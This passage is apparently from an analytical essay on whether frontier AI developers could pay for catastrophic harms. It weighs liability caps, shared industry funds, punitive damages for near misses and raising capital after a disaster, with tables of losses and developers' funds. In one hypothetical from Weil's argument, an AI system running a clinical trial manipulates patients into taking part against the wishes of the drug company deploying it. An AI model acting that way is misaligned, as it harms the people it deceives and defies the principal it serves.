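Most of the twelve losses are economic loss estimates. If courts award 30% of such a loss and find the developer 20% responsible, it owes 6%. The figures for the PG&E wildfires, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima stay as they are, because they are already bills that fell on the company held responsible. The other nine, again with liquid funds and a $16 billion cap, become:

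| Disaster or scenario | 6% of the loss | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | $0.3 billion | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| NotPetya | $0.6 billion | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| US cloud outage | $0.9 billion | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Texas storm | $4.8 billion to $7.8 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
| Hurricane Katrina | $7.5 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
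| US grid attack, mildest version | $15 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
| US grid attack, worst version | $61 billion | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
| Payments attack | $210 billion | Middle | Beyond | Middle | Beyond |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $960 billion | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond |

This changes 17 of the 48 entries in the first table, compared with 12 for the switch to market value. So uncertainty about what courts would award matters at least as much as the choice of how to measure a developer's wealth. Applying a single percentage to every disaster is also crude. In the Lloyd's model of the grid attack, the defendants and their insurers pay less than 2% of the loss, while a pandemic kills many people and could leave a developer owing about $700 billion, or 4% of the total. That is far more than any of the four developers holds in liquid funds, but less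 than the market value of Anthropic, OpenAI or Alphabet.

With the cap at $16 billion, half of the 48 entries stay the same whichever measure of wealth and share of the loss one uses, leaving aside OpenAI's unknown net assets:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet pay in full for the CrowdStrike outage, NotPetya and the cloud outage.
- The same three companies could pay for the PG&E wildfires and Deepwater Horizon, but the cap prevents it. This is also true of Fukushima for Anthropic and Alphabet.
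- Mistral cannot pay for the wildfires, Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima, either grid attack, the payments attack or COVID-19.

If the cap can also vary between $1 billion and $200 billion, only Mistral's seven entries stay the same. Even the larger companies' COVID-19 entries can change unless those companies have to pay the whole $16 trillion.

### Why a cap saves the richest developers most

In the payment formula, min(L, C, A), the cap, C, has no effect when it is larger than the firm's means, A. A $16 billion cap would not change how much Mistral could pay, even if it could sell itself for its full market value of $14 billion.

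For a richer firm, the middle band runs from C to A, so it is A − C wide. With a $16 billion cap and A measured by liquid funds, the band is $221 billion wide for Anthropic, $57 billion for OpenAI and zero for Mistral. This width is also the most the cap can save each firm. If each firm had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster larger than it could pay for, the cap would reduce Anthropic's expected liability by $221 million a year but would not reduce Mistral's.

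The middle band can also grow without a change in the law. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in liquid funds, so a $16 billion cap would have saved it at most about $4 billion. Less than a year later, the same cap could save it more than fifty times as much. If developers' wealth kept growing this fast, a cap that rose only with consumer prices would soon be low compared with what they could pay.

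### A test with a $20 billion liability

In a December 2025 article, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would ruin the frontier AI developers. That amount is the article's estimate of the maximum commercial insurance one company can buy, not of how much harm AI could do.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Trout puts their net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars and their market values in the low trillions, and considers any one of these facts nearly enough to settle the question. The sources Trout cites for net assets give total assets, which do not subtract debt. But the companies' accounts support the same conclusion, since even Meta, which had the lowest net assets of the four, had $183 billion.

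For the start-ups, Trout thought it very plausible that such a liability would lead to bankruptcy. The article's figures are mostly from the first half of 2025, and some are now far out of date:

| Developer | Yearly revenue, mid-2025 article | Value, mid-2025 article | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024, $13 billion projected for 2025 | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion (reported target) |
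| xAI | $0.1 billion | $80 billion | now part of SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion at its listing |
| Anthropic | about $2 billion | about $60 billion | about $1.5 trillion (diluted) |
| Mistral | about $0.03 billion | about $6 billion | about $14 billion |

Trout made partial exceptions for three of them. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money, if the liability did not scare off their investors. xAI seemed safer because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion. But limited liability protects that fortune, so it would help victims only if Musk chose to put more money into xAI.

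Anthropic and OpenAI would now pass the test without new investors. Anthropic's liquid funds are nearly twelve times the $20 billion liability. Rijo reports that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 34 times the yearly rate that Trout used. OpenAI's $73 billion, if that figure is right, would cover the liability more than three times over. Mistral would still fail, because its market value is less than $20 billion.

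In mid-2025, $20 billion was a third of Anthropic's value and a fifteenth of OpenAI's. The same shares of their current values would be about $500 billion for Anthropic and $83 billion for OpenAI. Both companies could now pay a $20 billion liability much more easily, but a disaster like the worst version of the grid attack could still cost more than either could pay.

The improvement could reverse. Based on figures reported by IBTimes UK, Anthropic's computing contracts will cost it an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while its sales in October 2026 were running at $81 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic will have to spend its liquid funds on chips or find a way out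 of some contracts. Trout likewise expected the start-ups to become either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

### Whether other distortions matter more

Trout concludes that limited means are not the main reason why frontier developers take too little care. This surprised Trout, whose earlier paper had treated them as the main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

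The race between developers is one of the distortions that Trout considers at least as important. Suppose releasing a model a month early would win a developer $1 billion of profit from its rivals and add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million, so even a developer that could pay for the whole disaster would release the model early, although its gain would come mostly from its rivals and society would gain little.

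Even a developer with unlimited money would also spend too little on safety research, because rivals can copy a new technique for controlling AI systems and the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey supports the view that there is too little safety research, but does not show whether races, copying or limited liability is the cause.

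A further distortion is that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Another is that one developer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, and the developer responsible would bear only part of that damage.

These arguments are plausible, but they don't show that limited means are unimportant. The thought experiment about Altman and Musk relies on the reader's intuition. Anthropic's liquid funds have since grown by far more than $80 billion, so researchers could in principle study whether the company became more careful. But over the same period its models became much more capable and politicians took more interest in AI, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the money.

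The choice of $20 billion also affects the conclusion. Trout wanted to know how much good compulsory insurance could do, so it makes sense to start from what insurers can cover. If a developer has $237 billion, another $20 billion of cover adds only 8% to what it can pay. That is true even if a disaster costs $16 trillion and the developer can pay hardly any of it. The result therefore shows that insurance would add little to what rich developers can pay, but not that they could pay for a catastrophe.

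### Losses too large for one company

Friedman considers much larger losses and argues that no single AI firm could cover them. An AI system could help spread a virus worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or damage infrastructure on a larger scale than Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion.

The argument still holds for COVID-19 but no longer for Hurricane Katrina. Anthropic could now pay for Katrina's $125 billion in losses and have $112 billion left, before counting its other debts. When the article appeared in October 2025, no specialised AI developer had that much money.

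Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer cannot pay, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its risk, under a formula that could include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have a similar system for insurers, in which the surviving companies help pay the claims of one that has failed. If OpenAI caused a $125 billion disaster and had $73 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $52 billion. Developers would therefore have a reason to watch their rivals and share safety techniques with them.

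Sharing the cost could also make developers less careful, because rivals would pay for part of the damage each one causes. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible developer use up its own money first. But letting that developer fail could be harmful if it was about to make an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. The other developers could then lend it the money instead.

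A shared fund would help most with losses that are too large for one developer to pay but small enough for all of them to pay together. Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI together hold roughly $820 billion in liquid funds, though some of the figures are one to two years old. That is more than three times the loss from the mildest grid attack. It also exceeds the $700 billion that a developer might owe for a pandemic like COVID-19, but it is only about 5% of the full $16 trillion loss from such a pandemic.

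With a low cap on damages, such a fund would matter only for disasters caused by small developers. If the law limited damages to $16 billion and OpenAI could pay $73 billion, OpenAI would pay the full $16 billion itself and its rivals would owe nothing. If Mistral caused a large disaster under the same cap, victims could receive $2 billion from Mistral and $14 billion from its rivals.

### Punitive damages for near misses

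Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that some harms would be too large for any court to make an AI developer pay for. If an AI system killed one million people, damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to care whether its system might kill one million people or ten million.

The first September 11 compensation fund paid roughly $3.5 million per death in 2026 prices. At that rate, compensation for one million deaths would cost $3.5 trillion. Anthropic's liquid funds would cover about 68,000 deaths, OpenAI's about 21,000 and Mistral's fewer than 600.

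Weil proposes charging developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger danger. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might manipulate people into taking part, against the wishes of the drug company using it. The patients' injuries may be modest, but the same tendency in a more capable system could do far more harm.

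Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. Suppose they happen n times as often as the catastrophe they warn of. The developer pays A, everything it has, if the catastrophe happens, and punitive damages D for each near miss. For its payments to match the catastrophe's full harm H on average, it needs

A + n · D = H, so D = (H − A) ÷ n

A developer cannot pay more than it has, so D cannot be more than A, and n must be at least H ÷ A − 1. If one million deaths count as a harm of $13 trillion, there must be at least 54 near misses per catastrophe for Anthropic, 177 for OpenAI and about 6,500 for Mistral. These are minimums, since a developer that had just paid for one near miss would have less money for the next.

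Weil makes a similar calculation from the largest insurable loss. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times that loss, but 10 near misses would probably be too few. With insurance of $20 billion, the limit would be $20 trillion at 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and $200 billion at 10. Nobody knows the true ratio. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that if near misses are rare, developers will have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

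The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that it rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a court could usually add less than $100 million, whereas the formula might require billions.

Weil opposes capping AI liability the way Price-Anderson caps nuclear liability. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is mainly meant to prevent disasters. A cap also does less damage to safety in nuclear power, because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe. Frontier AI has no equivalent safety rules.

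### How much the assumed loss explains

Most of the disagreement about whether developers can pay disappears once the loss is the same. The table gives the share of each loss that a developer could pay from its liquid funds, without a cap:

| Loss | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion liability | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | 100% | 58% | 2% |
| One million deaths, $3.5 trillion | 7% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
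| COVID-19 in the United States, $16 trillion | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 0.01% |

Trout does not claim that a start-up could pay for a pandemic, and Friedman and Weil do not deny that Alphabet could pay $20 billion. All three agree that competition makes developers less careful.

The remaining disagreement is about how much attention the rarest losses deserve. Suppose that each year Anthropic has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $20 billion loss and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $3.5 trillion loss. The expected harm is $3.7 billion a year, and Anthropic would pay for only about 12% of it, so limited means would be a serious problem even for one of the richest companies in the world. If the chance of the larger loss were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $235 million a year, and Anthropic would pay for about 86% of it. Limited means would then hardly matter, and it would be better to concentrate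 on the race and on safety research.

None of the three authors estimates these probabilities. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance of an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction. That suggests many experts take extreme outcomes seriously, but nobody would be left to sue after extinction, and the survey does not show how likely a $100 billion or $3 trillion loss is.

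### Raising new capital after an accident

A developer might pay more than its liquid funds by selling new shares. The most it could pay is then

A = F + (1 − d) · G

where F is its liquid funds, G the value of the rest of the business before the accident, after other debts, and d the fraction of that value that the accident destroys. For Anthropic F is $237 billion and G about $860 billion, at the share price of November 25. For OpenAI they are $73 billion and about $1.18 trillion.

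| Value of the business destroyed | Anthropic could pay | OpenAI could pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 50% | $670 billion | $660 billion |
| 90% | $320 billion | $190 billion |
| All | $237 billion | $73 billion |

New capital therefore greatly increases what a developer could pay, unless the accident ruins the business. If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, it could still pay for a disaster like Fukushima, but only barely. Anthropic could pay $700 billion for a pandemic only if its business kept more than half its value.

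If a developer's share price collapsed after a disaster, the amount it could pay would fall by less, because part of the drop would reflect the damages themselves. If investors expect a company to pay $300 billion, its shares should lose about $300 billion in value even if its business is unharmed, and this loss does not reduce what the company can raise to pay those damages. Only harm to the business does, for example if customers leave or a government orders the company to withdraw its models. After Deepwater Horizon, BP's market value fell by more than twice the eventual after-tax cost of the spill, so its share price at the worst moment would have been a poor guide to what it could pay.

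Uncertainty about the damages is a more serious problem. Suppose that after a disaster a company is worth $600 billion, including cash, and is equally likely to owe victims $100 billion or $900 billion. Its shareholders will end up with either $500 billion or nothing, so their shares are worth $250 billion on average. If the company sold $200 billion of new shares to pay claims quickly, old and new shareholders together would end up with either $700 billion or nothing, an average of $350 billion. The new investors would want $200 billion of that in return for their money, leaving the old shareholders with $150 billion.

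The old shareholders would lose $100 billion on average, because the new money would go to victims if the damages turned out to be high. They would prefer to wait until a court had decided the amount, even though investors were willing to buy. Victims could therefore wait years for a payment that the company could have made sooner.

Investors also have a limited amount of money to spend on shares. According to Asianet Newsable, they ordered about $500 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing, roughly seven times what was on offer. They might not have invested that much, because investors in a popular listing often order more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, who thought some of the demand might come from fear of missing out.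 Investors buying shares to rescue a developer after a catastrophe would not have that motive.

Share prices can also fall quickly without an accident. Anthropic's shares lost about 15% in the four trading days after their debut, or nearly $200 billion of market value. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% between early October and the listing, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). An AI disaster would probably hit the whole sector at once. The chip makers and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November would be among the most obvious companies to rescue it, but their shares would probably fall too.

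Anthropic may have better access to loans by then. According to The Korea Times, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company hopes to reach an investment-grade credit rating and to borrow at some point. A better rating would make borrowing cheaper in normal times, but it would help less after a disaster, when rating agencies would reconsider it. If Anthropic had already borrowed and spent money, its lenders would also have claims alongside those of the victims.

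A high liability cap could make it easier to raise capital, because investors would know the most the company might owe. In the example of the company worth $600 billion, a $500 billion cap would let it survive even the worse outcome, and the old shareholders would no longer lose by selling new shares at a fair price. But if the damages were $900 billion, victims would receive $500 billion instead of the $600 billion they could have taken from the company in bankruptcy. They would be better off with the cap only if bankruptcy destroyed more than $100 billion of the company's value.
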